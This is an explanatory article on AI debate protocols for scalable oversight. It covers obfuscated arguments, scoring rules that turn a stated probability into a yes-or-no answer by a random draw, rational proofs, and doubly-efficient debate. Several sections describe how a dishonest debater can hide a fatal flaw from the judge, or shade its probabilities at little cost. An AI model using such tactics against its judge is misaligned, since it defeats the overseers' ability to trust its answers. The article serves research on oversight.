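# Debate protocols that turn a reported probability into a yes-or-no answer by a trusted random draw

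## What is AI debate, and why ask a debater for a probability?

AI debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Two systems argue over a question, and a judge who could not have answered it alone decides which one wins. In some versions, a debater answers with a probability instead of a yes or no. A random draw that neither debater controls then turns the probability into a definite answer, which the rest of the debate tests. This extra step was added because people found a weakness in the original form of debate when they tried it.

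Developers train modern AI systems partly by rewarding the outputs that people judge to be good. This works as long as people can tell which outputs are good. But when a system writes a code change thousands of lines long, an expert may spend days checking it and still miss a flaw. *Scalable oversight* is the problem of how people with limited time and skill can supervise a system more capable than they are, perhaps with help from AI. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) give the example of an AI agent that carries out a study in quantitative social science. The agent makes many small choices that its instructions don't cover. It might compute hundreds of subgroup statistics and then write up the most surprising one, and a reader of the finished paper could not easily tell.

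### The 2018 proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate* to have a second system look for the flaws. Both agents see the question and state an answer. They take turns making short statements, then a human judge picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one agent gains, the other loses, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

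Irving and colleagues give the example of a question about where to go on holiday. One agent says Alaska and the other says Bali. Bali sounds better because it is warmer, until the first agent points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The second agent replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The beaches and the February weather never come up, because a debate follows a single line of argument, the one that two strong opponents think will decide the question. The judge only has to settle the point where that line ends. The scheme depends on a claim that Irving and colleagues state openly and regard as an empirical matter: "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

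Recursion lets a short debate settle a long calculation. Suppose a debater claims that there are 26 prime numbers up to 100, when there are 25. The opponent demands a count for each half of the range. The two counts must add up to 26, so the debater says 16 for the numbers up to 50 and 10 for the rest. There are only 15 primes up to 50, so the opponent challenges that half. They keep halving the range, and each time the opponent challenges the half with the extra prime. After seven halvings in all, the debater has to defend the claim that 49 is prime, and the judge only needs to know that 49 is 7 times 7 to reject it. Nobody could count the primes up to a 100-digit number one by one, but about 330 halvings would still lead to a single number that a computer can check quickly.

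Irving and colleagues proved more generally that, with perfect play on both sides, a judge limited to quick calculations can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time. Their only experiment was small, with two programs that were shown a handwritten digit and revealed it pixel by pixel to a classifier that received no other information. The classifier identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when given six random pixels. When an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing the six, the honest one won on 88.9% of the images.

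Later experiments used people and language models as judges. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes three studies from 2023 and 2024 as finding that judges were more accurate after a debate than after talking to a single AI adviser that had to defend the wrong answer half the time. A paper from October 2026 reports a more mixed result in its title, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

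### What a protocol should guarantee

A debate protocol sets the rules for how the two systems argue and how the judge rewards them. The *prover* is the debater who states an answer and breaks it into subclaims. Theorists want two guarantees. *Completeness* means that an honest prover with a correct answer does well against any opponent. *Soundness* means that a suitable opponent can hold a prover with a wrong answer to a low reward. A judge can easily achieve completeness alone by believing every prover, or soundness alone by believing none.

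Proofs about such rules need a mathematical stand-in for the judge. Like earlier theoretical work, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses an *oracle*, a black box that answers one small yes-or-no question in a single step. Each call to the oracle stands for asking a person to judge something, so a good protocol makes few calls.

### Obfuscated arguments

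The 2018 theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. A real debater may know that an argument is wrong without knowing where the error is. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), report that their team had this problem when human debaters argued over physics questions in front of lay judges. The team accepted judges who passed a test of critical reasoning but got at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that the questions would be hard for them.

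At first the dishonest side dodged questions, or used a vague phrase and later claimed whichever meaning suited it. In response, the team required debaters to set out separate claims, one of which became the subject of the next round. The team also let a debater question a copy of its opponent from earlier in the debate, to catch the opponent changing its story. When the debaters were people, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part could stand in for the copy.

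Even after the repairs, a dishonest debater could often build a long argument containing a fatal error that the honest debater could not find. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this was possible for all the physics questions they had been studying, and they had no fix despite trying hard to make debate work. They published no error rates and had not systematically checked whether other experts could find the flaws, so this is one team's considered experience rather than a measurement.

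Researchers now call this an *obfuscated argument*, meaning a false argument that both debaters may know is flawed although neither can find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano give a recipe for making one, which is cleanest in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, choose some statement A that is as likely to be true as not, and assert both "A" and "if A then F". Exactly one of these is false, the second if A is true and the first if A is false. Anyone who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which to attack. A slight variant splits each statement again, so that a true statement yields two true ones and a false statement yields one true and one false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 statements, only one of them false, and an opponent who challenges one at random has about one chance in a thousand of finding it.

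*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) compares this problem to one programmers know informally, a code change that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, and its author probably doesn't know where they are either.

Honest arguments can also be long, with every step needed, so the judge can't simply let the doubter win. A dishonest opponent can claim that some step in a correct argument is false but that it can't tell which. This looks much the same to the judge as a real obfuscated argument, because every step the judge checks in the honest argument turns out right, and so does almost every step in the obfuscated one. A judge who sides with the prover gives up soundness, and one who sides with the doubter gives up completeness. Barnes, commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, wrote that she had always seen this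 as a problem of completeness, since one can get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated.

### A number with no visible factors

The standard worked example concerns prime numbers and depends on the difference between knowing that a number has factors and knowing what they are. If 91 were prime, for example, then by Fermat's little theorem 2⁹⁰ would leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 91. It leaves 64, so 91 is composite, but the calculation doesn't produce a factor. The Miller–Rabin test refines this idea and runs quickly even on numbers hundreds of digits long.

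Finding the factors of such a number is much harder. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher used the company's AI, Claude, to factor an 896-bit challenge number (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*). But *New RSA number factored* estimates that a 2,048-bit number would take roughly ten billion times the effort of an 862-bit one. In December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some internet cryptography. As of 5 December 2026, nobody has published a fast method for factoring. If somebody does, the example will need a different hard search problem, but its logic will stay the same.

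Now suppose *x* is the product of two different huge primes, and the question is whether *x* is prime. A dishonest prover answers yes. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' version, the prover divides the numbers up to *x* into intervals and claims that each interval contains no factor of *x*. The intervals only need to run from 2 to the square root of *x*, because every composite number has a factor in that range. This *x* has exactly one, so if there are ten intervals, nine of the prover's subclaims are true and one is false.

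The opponent has run the Miller–Rabin test and is sure that a factor exists, as is the prover. To win, the opponent must challenge the false subclaim, but unless it can factor *x*, it can't reliably do better than picking at random, which gives it a one in ten chance. The prover then divides the chosen interval into ten more, and the opponent must guess again. After *d* rounds, the chance that it has picked the false subclaim every time is 1 in 10ᵈ. Once it picks an interval without a factor, everything the prover says from then on is true, and the judge will confirm it at the end.

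Barnes and Christiano call their version of this example simplistic and doubt that it would defeat a real debate. A judge might well see that a proof about a primality test is easier to check than a claim about all possible factors, and so distrust how the prover divides up the problem. They worried instead about the physics arguments, where they could find no similar reason for a judge to be suspicious.

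### What the honest opponent can say

The opponent knows that one of the ten subclaims is false, but not which one. Suppose the rules require it to mark each subclaim true or false. If it marks all ten true, it concedes the debate, because together the subclaims imply that *x* is prime. If it marks one false, it will pick the wrong one nine times in ten. If it marks all ten false, nine of its marks will be wrong. None of the 1,024 ways to mark the subclaims expresses what the opponent knows.

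Giving each subclaim a 9/10 probability of being true expresses that knowledge. These probabilities are also *calibrated*, meaning that they match how often the claims are true, so nine in ten of the claims to which a calibrated debater gives 90% turn out true. Irving and colleagues had already suggested in 2018 that when an argument combines many weak pieces of evidence, debaters might state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent could attack a weak point only if the debater had overstated their confidence in it.

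Ten separate probabilities of 90% don't show how the subclaims depend on one another. If the subclaims were independent, the probability that all ten are true would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, but the opponent knows they can't all be true. Barnes and Christiano had the same problem with two claims of which exactly one was false, and they solved it by making each probability conditional on the claims before it. Here the opponent gives the first subclaim a probability of 9/10. Assuming each time that all the earlier subclaims are true, it gives the second 8/9, the third 7/8, and so on down to 1/2 for the ninth and 0 for the tenth. The product is zero, which is the correct probability that all ten are true. In prover-estimator debate, the 2025 protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the opponent also states probabilities for whole combinations of answers.

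So if the opponent must answer subclaim by subclaim, it has to answer with probabilities. A protocol can also let the opponent object to the argument as a whole. In Li and colleagues' protocol, the opponent can do this without probabilities, by showing that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in single subclaims.

### From a probability to an answer

A probability does not fit directly into a recursive debate. The rule that combines the subclaims ("*x* is prime if all ten hold") works on definite yeses and noes, and the oracle never returns 0.9. The protocols that use probabilities bridge the gap in three steps:

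1. **Report.** A debater states how probable it is that a claim is true.
2. **Draw.** A random source that no debater can predict beforehand, or influence, produces a "yes" with exactly that probability and otherwise a "no".
3. **Test.** The players check this sampled answer, or the consistency of the probabilities behind it, against the other debater's claims and finally against a human judgement. The rewards depend on the result.

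Suppose a water meter keeps turning with every tap shut, so one of ten buried pipe joints must be leaking. The plumber cannot tell which, and gives each joint a 90% chance of being sound. The householder rolls a ten-sided die to pick the one joint that will count as leaking. The ten sampled answers are then consistent with the meter, whereas ten separate rolls would have declared every joint sound about a third of the time. The householder then digs up joint number one to check it. One check is weak evidence about the plumber's honesty, because the sampled answer would disagree with the pipe nearly one time in five even if the plumber were honest. Over a hundred such houses, however, the die would mark joint number one as leaking about ten times, and about ten of those hundred joints really would leak. If the plumber had said 50%, the draws would have marked about fifty as leaking, and comparing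 them with the joints dug up would have shown that the figure was wrong.

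## When does a random draw reward an honest probability?

A householder who checks a hundred houses can catch a plumber who gives false figures. But a claim in a debate usually comes up only once, so the reward for that claim has to make honesty worthwhile. Whether it does depends on how the payment uses the random draw, and the most obvious method rewards exaggeration.

A reporter believes that a claim is true with probability *q*, say 0.7, and reports a probability *p*. The truth will come out later. A payment rule is a *proper scoring rule* if reporting *p* = *q* maximizes the reporter's expected payment, whatever *q* is. It is *strictly* proper if every other report has a lower expected payment. Strictness matters because a flat fee is also proper, even though it pays the same for every report.

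### Paying for a match

Suppose the payer draws a sampled answer, which is "yes" with probability *p*, and pays one dollar if it matches the truth. There are two ways to get a match: the claim is true and the draw is "yes", or the claim is false and the draw is "no". The expected payment is

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

A reporter who believes a claim has a 0.7 chance of being true earns 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58 on average by reporting 0.7. Reporting 1 earns 0.70, because the draw then always comes out "yes" and the claim is true seven times in ten. The formula for this reporter simplifies to 0.3 + 0.4*p*, so a higher report always earns more. Anyone whose belief is above one half earns the most by reporting 1, and anyone whose belief is below one half by reporting 0, so the payer learns only which side of one half the belief is on. The plumber who gives each pipe joint a 90% chance of being sound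 would earn 0.82 per joint by reporting that, and 0.90 by calling every joint sound.

The mistake is easy to miss because, over many claims honestly reported at 70%, about 70% of the sampled answers are "yes" and about 70% of the claims are true. But the payment depends on whether each sampled answer is correct, and an honest report produces the less likely answer three times in ten. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) makes the same objection to grading a language model by the probability it gave to the word that actually came next, because a model gets the highest average grade by putting all its probability on the most frequent word.

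### Drawing twice

One repair is to draw two independent sampled answers from the same report, and to charge the reporter when they agree with each other. The payment is

2·[first draw matches the truth] − [the two draws match each other],

where each bracket counts as 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. The two draws are both "yes" with probability *p*² and both "no" with probability (1 − *p*)², so the expected payment is

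2[*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)] − [*p*² + (1 − *p*)²].

Completing the square turns this into

*q*² + (1 − *q*)² − 2(*p* − *q*)².

The reporter can't affect the first two terms. The last is zero when *p* equals *q* and negative otherwise, so only an honest report earns the most on average. With a belief of 0.7, an honest report earns 0.58 on average, a report of one half earns 0.50, and a report of 1 earns 0.40. A report of 1 does badly because the two draws then always agree, so the reporter loses the full charge every time.

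This is a randomized version of the Brier score, or quadratic score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for grading weather forecasts. People normally compute the score without draws, as twice the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, minus the sum of the squares of all the probabilities in the forecast. The draws give the same result on average because the chance that two of them agree equals that sum of squares. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) uses the same fact to estimate an expected quadratic score from samples alone, by drawing two and recording whether they are equal.

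For a single yes-or-no claim, random draws add nothing, because the score can be calculated directly from the reported probability. They become useful when there are too many possible outcomes to list. The language model in *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* produces several words at a time and can only generate samples, so the probability it gives to a phrase can't be read directly. Its developers therefore use two samples to estimate its Brier score. To check the method, they applied it to conventional models whose probabilities they could read, and compared the scores with the standard measure of prediction error at many points during training. The correlation was −0.966, which is negative because better predictions raise this Brier score and lower the error.

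Azar and Micali (2012), in *Rational Proofs*, prove that without a random draw, a strictly proper rule that looks up the reported probability of at most a quarter of the possible outcomes must have unlimited payments. A rule that makes one random draw from the report and two look-ups can be strictly proper with limited payments.

For a yes-or-no claim there is a simpler way to describe the two-draw score. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* counts both draws against the truth, instead of counting the first one twice, which leaves the average unchanged. If there are only two possible answers, the score then comes to 1 whenever at least one draw is right, and to −1 when both are wrong. So the payer can simply award a prize if at least one of the two sampled answers is right. The reporter loses only if the claim is true and both draws say "no", or if it is false and both say "yes". The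 chance of winning is

1 − *q*(1 − *p*)² − (1 − *q*)*p*²,

which is 0.79 for an honest report of 0.7 and 0.70 for a report of 1. A second draw helps only if it can differ from the first, and a reporter who claims certainty throws it away.

### The threshold draw

The other repair uses the draw to choose between two bets. The payer draws a number *u* at random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. If *u* is at most *p*, the reporter wins a prize if the claim is true. If *u* is greater than *p*, the reporter wins the prize with probability *u*, whether or not the claim is true.

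The first case comes up with probability *p*, as often as a sampled "yes", and leads to the same bet on the claim as before. The two schemes differ after a "no". When the payer rewards a single match, a "no" commits the reporter to betting against the claim, and a reporter who gives the claim a 0.7 chance expects to win that bet only three times in ten. Here a "no" leads to a lottery whose chance of winning is higher than the probability the reporter stated.

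The bet on the claim contributes *pq* to the expected payment. The lottery contributes the average of *u* over the range from *p* to 1, weighted by the chance of landing there, which is (1 − *p*²)/2. Together they give

*pq* + (1 − *p*²)/2.

The slope of this expression is *q* − *p*, so the expression rises until the report *p* reaches the true belief *q* and falls after that. An honest report of 0.7 wins with probability 0.745.

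The same result follows without calculus. A reporter with a belief of 0.7 would rather bet on the claim than take a lottery with a 0.6 chance of winning, but would prefer a lottery with a 0.8 chance to the bet. The payer uses the reported number as the cutoff, giving the reporter the bet if *u* is below it and the lottery if *u* is above it. If the reporter says 0.9 and *u* is 0.8, the reporter gets a bet worth 0.7 instead of a lottery worth 0.8. If the reporter says 0.5 and *u* is 0.6, the reporter gets a lottery worth 0.6 instead of a bet worth 0.7. When *u* falls outside the gap between report and belief, the false report changes nothing, so a false report sometimes hurts the reporter and never helps.

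The table gives the average payment under each rule for a reporter whose true belief is 0.7.

| Report | One draw matches the truth | Two-draw score | At least one of two draws is right | Threshold draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.725 |
| 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.740 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.745 |
| 0.8 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.740 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.725 |
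| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.700 |

In the last three columns, the honest report gives the highest chance of winning, but nearby reports do almost as well. A reporter who believes 0.7 but reports 0.6 lowers their chance of winning by one percentage point when they need one right draw out of two, and by half a point under the threshold draw. Under any strictly proper rule with a smooth expected payment, the slope of that payment is zero at the honest report, so small lies always reduce it little compared with large ones.

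Economists first used the threshold draw to elicit prices. In 1964 Becker, DeGroot and Marschak described a way to find out what something is worth to its owner. The owner names a lowest acceptable price, the experimenter draws a price at random, and the sale goes ahead at the drawn price if it is at least as high as the named price. The named price affects whether the sale happens but not how much the owner receives, so the owner has no reason to misstate it. David Grether adapted the idea to probabilities in 1981, and Edi Karni gave it a general treatment in 2009. Experimenters still use it. In *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024), people state a belief and then how confident they are that it is within three percentage points of the correct figure. A threshold draw on the stated confidence decides whether the experimenters pay them for the accuracy of the belief.

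### Paying in chances instead of money

Under both repairs, honesty maximizes an average, but people don't always try to maximize their average money. Suppose a payer uses the quadratic score and pays 1 − (1 − *p*)² dollars for a report of *p* if the claim is true and 1 − *p*² dollars if it is false. A reporter who believes the probability is 0.7 and says so receives 91 cents if the claim is true or 51 cents if it is false. A report of 0.65 would bring about 88 cents or 58 cents, which is slightly less on average but varies less. If the reporter's satisfaction grows with the square root of the money, the best report is about 0.65. A risk-averse reporter gives a number closer to one half, and the payer can't tell this from real doubt.

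The remedy is to use the same two figures as chances of winning one fixed prize. The honest reporter then has a 91% chance of the prize if the claim is true and a 51% chance if it is false, or 79% overall. Because the only possible results are winning the prize and not winning it, the reporter prefers a larger overall chance of winning, however much they dislike risk. Only reporting their true belief gives them the largest chance.

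According to *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (2025), Smith introduced this approach in 1961 and Hossain and Okui made it popular. In *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (2013), Hossain and Okui have the payer compute the prediction's error, draw an independent random number, and award the prize if the error is smaller than that number. With squared error, the chances of winning are those given above.

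These are also the chances of getting at least one right answer in two draws, so the binarized rule and the two-draw score give the same incentive in different units. Wilson and Vespa, in *Paired-Uniform Scoring*, use this to run the rule without formulas. The payer draws two random numbers between 0 and 100. The reporter wins if the claim is true and the report is greater than at least one of the numbers, or if the claim is false and the report is less than at least one of them. For field surveys, they replace the random numbers with two ten-sided dice and ask for an interval instead of an exact figure.

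Paying with a chance at a prize still assumes that the reporter values the prize equally whether the claim is true or false. Someone asked for the probability that a flood will destroy their house may value a hundred dollars more if it does, which would give them a reason to overstate the probability. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) describes this problem as perhaps the biggest recognized pitfall of paying people for their beliefs, because every scoring rule, binarized or not, needs the assumption.

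### What people do in the laboratory

Early experiments favoured the binarized rule. Hossain and Okui tested it and the quadratic rule paid in money on the same people, and found that reports were closer to the true probability under the binarized rule. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020) obtained the same result in *Replication*, where each person saw only one rule. Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout found evidence that paying in chances makes people behave as if they were indifferent to risk.

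These comparisons show that one rule beats another, but not whether people who understand the better rule tell the truth. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested this in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*. They told students at the University of Pittsburgh the chance that a computer would pick a red urn rather than a blue one, for example three in ten, and then asked them for that same chance, so the students already had the right answer. The prize under the binarized rule was $8. Each student played ten rounds and made two more guesses in each round after seeing balls drawn from the chosen urn.

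All the students were told that an accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning. About 60 of them also saw the exact winning chances for any number they might enter. In this group, 41.5% of reports differed from the probability the students had just read. When that probability was 20%, 30%, 70% or 80%, 52.8% of reports were false, and more of these moved towards one half than towards the nearer extreme. Seeing the winning chances made students less honest, since in another group of 60 who did not see them, only 21.7% of reports were false, with no pull towards one half.

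A third group saw the winning chances and had a calculator that combined the two cases into one overall chance. They misreported 39.8% of the probabilities other than one half. Comparing the three groups, Danz and colleagues attribute roughly 38% of the first group's false reports to confusion about the task, about 25% to trouble combining chances, and the remaining 37% to some other feature of the incentives. These shares are rough because the improvement from the calculator was of borderline statistical significance.

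The other feature may be that entering 50% gives a 75% chance of winning whichever urn it is. Several students wrote that they had stuck to 50% for this reason, and one called it "my best chance of making the most money". If the true chance is 70%, reporting it honestly would have raised the overall chance of winning from 75% to 79%, but the chance would have been only 51% if the less likely urn was the one used. Students who preferred the safe option in a separate test of attitudes to risk were no more likely to misreport, so ordinary risk aversion doesn't explain the misreporting.

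The stakes were also very small. A student who was told 70% but reported 60% lowered their chance of winning an $8 prize by one percentage point, which is worth 8 cents. The experimenters paid for only two of each student's thirty guesses, so the average cost was about half a cent per guess, and a student who liked round numbers had little reason not to use them.

Sun (2022), in *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility*, found that false reports also became more common under the threshold draw when people learned how it determined their pay. Sun attributes this to misunderstanding, since the participants spent just as long on the task. *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, a 2024 review by Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, concludes that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage truthful reports.

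The way a mechanism is presented seems to affect its accuracy. *Belief elicitation in the presence of naïve respondents* compared two forms of Karni's mechanism, one in which people declare a number and one that runs like a clock. The clock form was more accurate when the group included enough naïve participants, partly because it kept some of their answers out of the data and partly because more people found the best strategy.

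The simplest fix is to tell people that honesty is in their interest and leave out the arithmetic. *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* adds that an experimenter can honestly say this only if it is true of everything the participant is doing. Someone who plays a game and also predicts its result may change how they play to make the prediction come true. The same problem applies to debate, because the debater who states a probability goes on to make other moves in the same game.

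It is less clear what the students' mistakes imply for AI debaters. Some of the confusion may have no counterpart in AI, because training adjusts a system according to the rewards it receives, whether or not it can combine two probabilities correctly. But AI debaters do face the same shallow peak in expected reward. A system that states 0.6 when its best estimate is 0.7 loses very little on average, and random variation will hide that loss over a short run of debates.

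### Checking one case out of 2ⁿ

In the cases so far, somebody always learns whether the claim was true. In a debate about a long argument, often nobody can check the main claim, so the protocol needs something smaller to check instead. *Rational Proofs* shows how a scoring rule can still work, at least for problems that amount to counting.

Azar and Micali consider a logical formula with *n* variables, each of which can be true or false. There are 2ⁿ ways to set the variables, and the question is how many of them make the whole formula true. For a hundred variables there are about 10³⁰ settings, and nobody knows a fast way to count the ones that work. A very powerful prover can find the number, but the verifier can only try out a few settings. The protocol has three steps:

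1. The prover states a count, *y*. Dividing it by 2ⁿ gives the fraction of settings that supposedly satisfy the formula.
2. The verifier flips *n* coins to pick one setting at random, and checks whether it satisfies the formula.
3. The verifier pays the prover by the Brier score, treating the stated fraction as a forecast of that one check.

If 70% of the settings satisfy the formula, a random setting gives a "yes" with probability 0.7. The prover is then in the same position as the reporter with a belief of 0.7, and earns the most on average by stating the true fraction. Because the prover knows the exact count, the only uncertainty comes from the verifier's random draw, so the prover must not be able to predict that draw before stating the count.

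For a stated fraction *f*, the verifier pays 2*f* − [*f*² + (1 − *f*)²] + 1 if the setting satisfies the formula. If it doesn't, 2(1 − *f*) replaces 2*f*. The added 1 keeps the payment between 0 and 2. The prover sends only the number *f*, with no supporting argument, and the verifier's work grows in proportion to the length of the formula.

The verifier gets something weaker than a proof. One check can't show that a count is wrong, and the verifier accepts whatever number the prover sends. Azar and Micali rely entirely on the prover wanting the largest expected payment, and the difference in payment can be tiny. As with the two-draw score, an error in the stated fraction lowers the prover's expected payment by twice the square of the error. With n variables, a count that is off by one makes the fraction wrong by 1/2ⁿ, so the expected loss is 2/4ⁿ. That is about two millionths for ten variables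 and about 10⁻⁶⁰ for a hundred, which is too small to pay in real money.

A lazy prover can earn nearly the full expected payment without getting close to the exact count. Suppose it tries a thousand random settings and reports the fraction that satisfied the formula. If the true fraction is 0.7, its estimate will typically be off by about one and a half percentage points, which lowers its expected payment of 1.58 by an average of 0.0004. Finding the exact count might take years of computing and would raise the expected payment by less than 0.03%.

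An estimate is good enough for some purposes, but not for deciding whether at least half of the settings satisfy the formula. With ten variables there are 1,024 settings, so the answer is yes if 512 satisfy the formula and no if 511 do. A prover whose count is off by one can therefore give the wrong answer and lose almost no reward.

Later work measures this weakness by the *utility gap*, which is based on the smallest loss a prover can take for leading the verifier to a wrong answer. In *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees*, Chen, McCauley and Singh (2018) observe that under many protocols an honest prover may earn only a fraction of a cent more than a dishonest one. Multiplying all the payments would widen the difference but increase the budget by the same factor, so they compare protocols on a fixed budget.

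A second prover can help. In *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers* (Chen, McCauley and Singh, 2015), the verifier questions several provers who share the payment but can't communicate once the questions begin, and checks their answers against one another. For a large class of problems, two provers are enough to ensure that a wrong answer costs them a fixed share of the payment, however long the input is. These provers are on the same side, unlike debaters, but in both cases the verifier benefits from having a second set of answers to compare.

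When the gap is large enough, the protocol can work without a payment. Chen and colleagues (2018) convert the expected payment into a probability that the verifier accepts the claim, just as a quadratic score can be converted into a chance of a prize. If true claims earn noticeably more than false ones, the verifier will accept them noticeably more often, and the result is an ordinary proof system with completeness and soundness.

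A small gap causes more trouble when the verifier asks several questions in a row. The prover might lie on the first answer and accept a small loss if the lie leads to later questions with larger rewards. Azar and Micali prevent this by shrinking the later rewards until their total is less than the smallest possible loss from lying now. For counts out of 1,024, the second answer earns about a millionth as much as the first, and the third about a millionth as much as the second.

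## How can a long computation be checked when each step is drawn from a stated probability?

Azar and Micali keep a prover honest over several questions by making each reward a tiny fraction of the one before. This doesn't work for a computation with thousands of steps, because even the hundredth answer would earn almost nothing. A debate protocol can keep the stakes the same at every step, because an opponent checks each answer and can stop the debate at a bad one.

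*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents such a protocol for long computations that depend on human judgement. "Doubly-efficient" means it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. An honest debater needs little more effort than it would take to solve the problem alone, and the number of questions the judge puts to people doesn't grow with the length of the computation. A dishonest debater must lose more often than it wins, even with unlimited computing power.

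### If people always agreed

The computation can be a plan in ordinary language that a person could carry out in *T* small steps. Some steps are mechanical, such as adding two numbers, and others require human judgement. Suppose first that everyone would make the same judgement at each of these steps. The prover writes out the result of every step, and the opponent picks one step to dispute. The judge checks only that step, taking the earlier results it uses as given, and so needs at most one human judgement. If the prover's answer is right, an honest prover always wins, because every step is correct. If the answer is wrong, an honest opponent always wins, because it can carry out the plan itself and find an incorrect step.

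But people disagree, so in the conference version of their paper, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) treat a human judgement as the answer of a person picked at random. If three people in four would say that a study has a serious flaw, the answer is "yes" with probability 3/4. A prover that writes "no" at that step hasn't made a mistake, since one person in four would have said the same. This breaks the simple protocol, because a dishonest prover could choose the minority answer whenever it helped, and the opponent could never show that any single step was wrong.

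In the protocol for random judgements, the prover only states how likely a "yes" is, and a random draw picks the answer.

### The protocol step by step

The prover claims that the plan would end in "yes" at least two thirds of the time, and the opponent disputes this. Each step produces one bit, which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The debaters go through the *T* steps in order, and at each one:

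1. The prover states the probability that the next bit is 1, given the earlier bits that this step uses.
2. The debaters jointly produce a random number between 0 and 1 that neither of them controls. The bit is 1 if this number is no greater than the stated probability, and 0 otherwise.
3. The opponent either lets the debate go on, in which case later steps build on this bit, or stops it and disputes the stated probability.

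If the opponent stops the debate at a step, the judge samples that step many times with the same earlier bits and measures how often the result is 1. The opponent wins if this fraction differs from the stated probability by at least a fixed tolerance. Otherwise, the prover wins. If the opponent never stops the debate, the last bit decides the winner, so the prover can lose even if nobody disputed any statement.

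The judge tests only the probability that the prover stated, not whether the drawn bit was right. If the true probability of a 1 is 3/4, an honest prover will get a 0 one time in four, so a 0 is no evidence of a lie. The prover also isn't rewarded when a bit matches what a particular person would have said, because that would encourage it to exaggerate the probability.

In the paper, the opponent sees the bit before deciding whether to stop the debate. A dishonest opponent could wait for an inconvenient bit and then dispute the probability behind it, but the judge ignores the bit and checks the probability by sampling. If the prover's number was accurate, the sample will confirm it at least 98% of the time, and the opponent will lose a debate it might have won by letting it run. Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, posted code for a version of the protocol in which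 the opponent must accept or reject the probability before the draw, so its decision can't depend on the bit.

### Does caffeine help students learn?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the protocol with a researcher who wants to combine studies on whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The researcher's written plan is to search for studies, drop any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomized trials that measure final exam results after at least six weeks, and run the statistics. The prover carries out the plan and lists everything relevant to each decision, such as the passage that justifies including a study.

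Whether a study has a clear flaw is a matter of judgement. Suppose the prover states a probability of 3/4 that a person would find one. If the random number is 0.62, which is below 3/4, the answer is "yes" and the study is dropped from all later steps. If it is 0.90, the study stays in. If the study is dropped and the opponent disputes the 3/4, the judge sends the question to human raters, and the prover wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to 3/4.

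The random draws decide which studies count, imitating the way a real review would depend on who happened to read each study. The guarantee covers only questions for which the answer from such a review would be "yes" more than two thirds of the time or less than one third. It doesn't apply if the evidence on caffeine is so mixed that the conclusion depends on the choice of raters.

The researcher can also let the prover propose the plan. The prover then justifies the plan step by step, and the debate covers both the justification and the execution.

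### How small errors add up

The opponent can't dispute every tiny error, because the judge's sample is never exact either. The prover can therefore misstate each probability slightly, and over thousands of steps these errors might change the result.

The effect of small errors in the stated probabilities depends on the plan. Suppose a contract passes only if each of its thousand clauses passes, and each clause has a probability of 0.9999. The contract then passes about 90% of the time. If the prover states 0.999 for each clause instead, an error of less than a tenth of a percentage point, the contract passes only about 37% of the time. But suppose the plan picks one person at random from a large population and reports their answer. If the prover's figure for every person is too low by 0.01, the chance of a final "yes" falls by only 0.01.

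Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this sensitivity by a number *K*. A plan is *K-Lipschitz* if

change in the chance of a final "yes" < *K* × largest change in the probability of any single answer,

for every possible way of changing those probabilities. The random pick has a *K* of about 1, and the contract has a *K* of at least 600. For any plan, *K* is at most roughly proportional to the number of steps.

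In the 2024 version, Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend this condition by comparing two statistics about a population. Small errors in people's answers hardly affect the average answer, but a single error changes whether the number of "yes" answers is odd or even. They argue that asking for the second statistic is almost meaningless when the data come from imperfect human judgements. This is persuasive for the odd-or-even question, but less so for the contract. They motivate their work with laws and contracts, where a misplaced comma has cost millions, and a document in which every passage has to be right is likely to have a large *K*.

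### What the guarantee costs

The protocol sets a precision parameter *d* to 150*K*, rounded up. The judge draws 192*d*² log 100 samples of a disputed step and uses a tolerance of 1/(4*d*). Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, with these settings, an honest prover with a correct claim wins at least 60% of the time against any opponent (a completeness of 3/5), and any prover with a wrong claim wins at most 40% of the time against an honest opponent (a soundness of 2/5).

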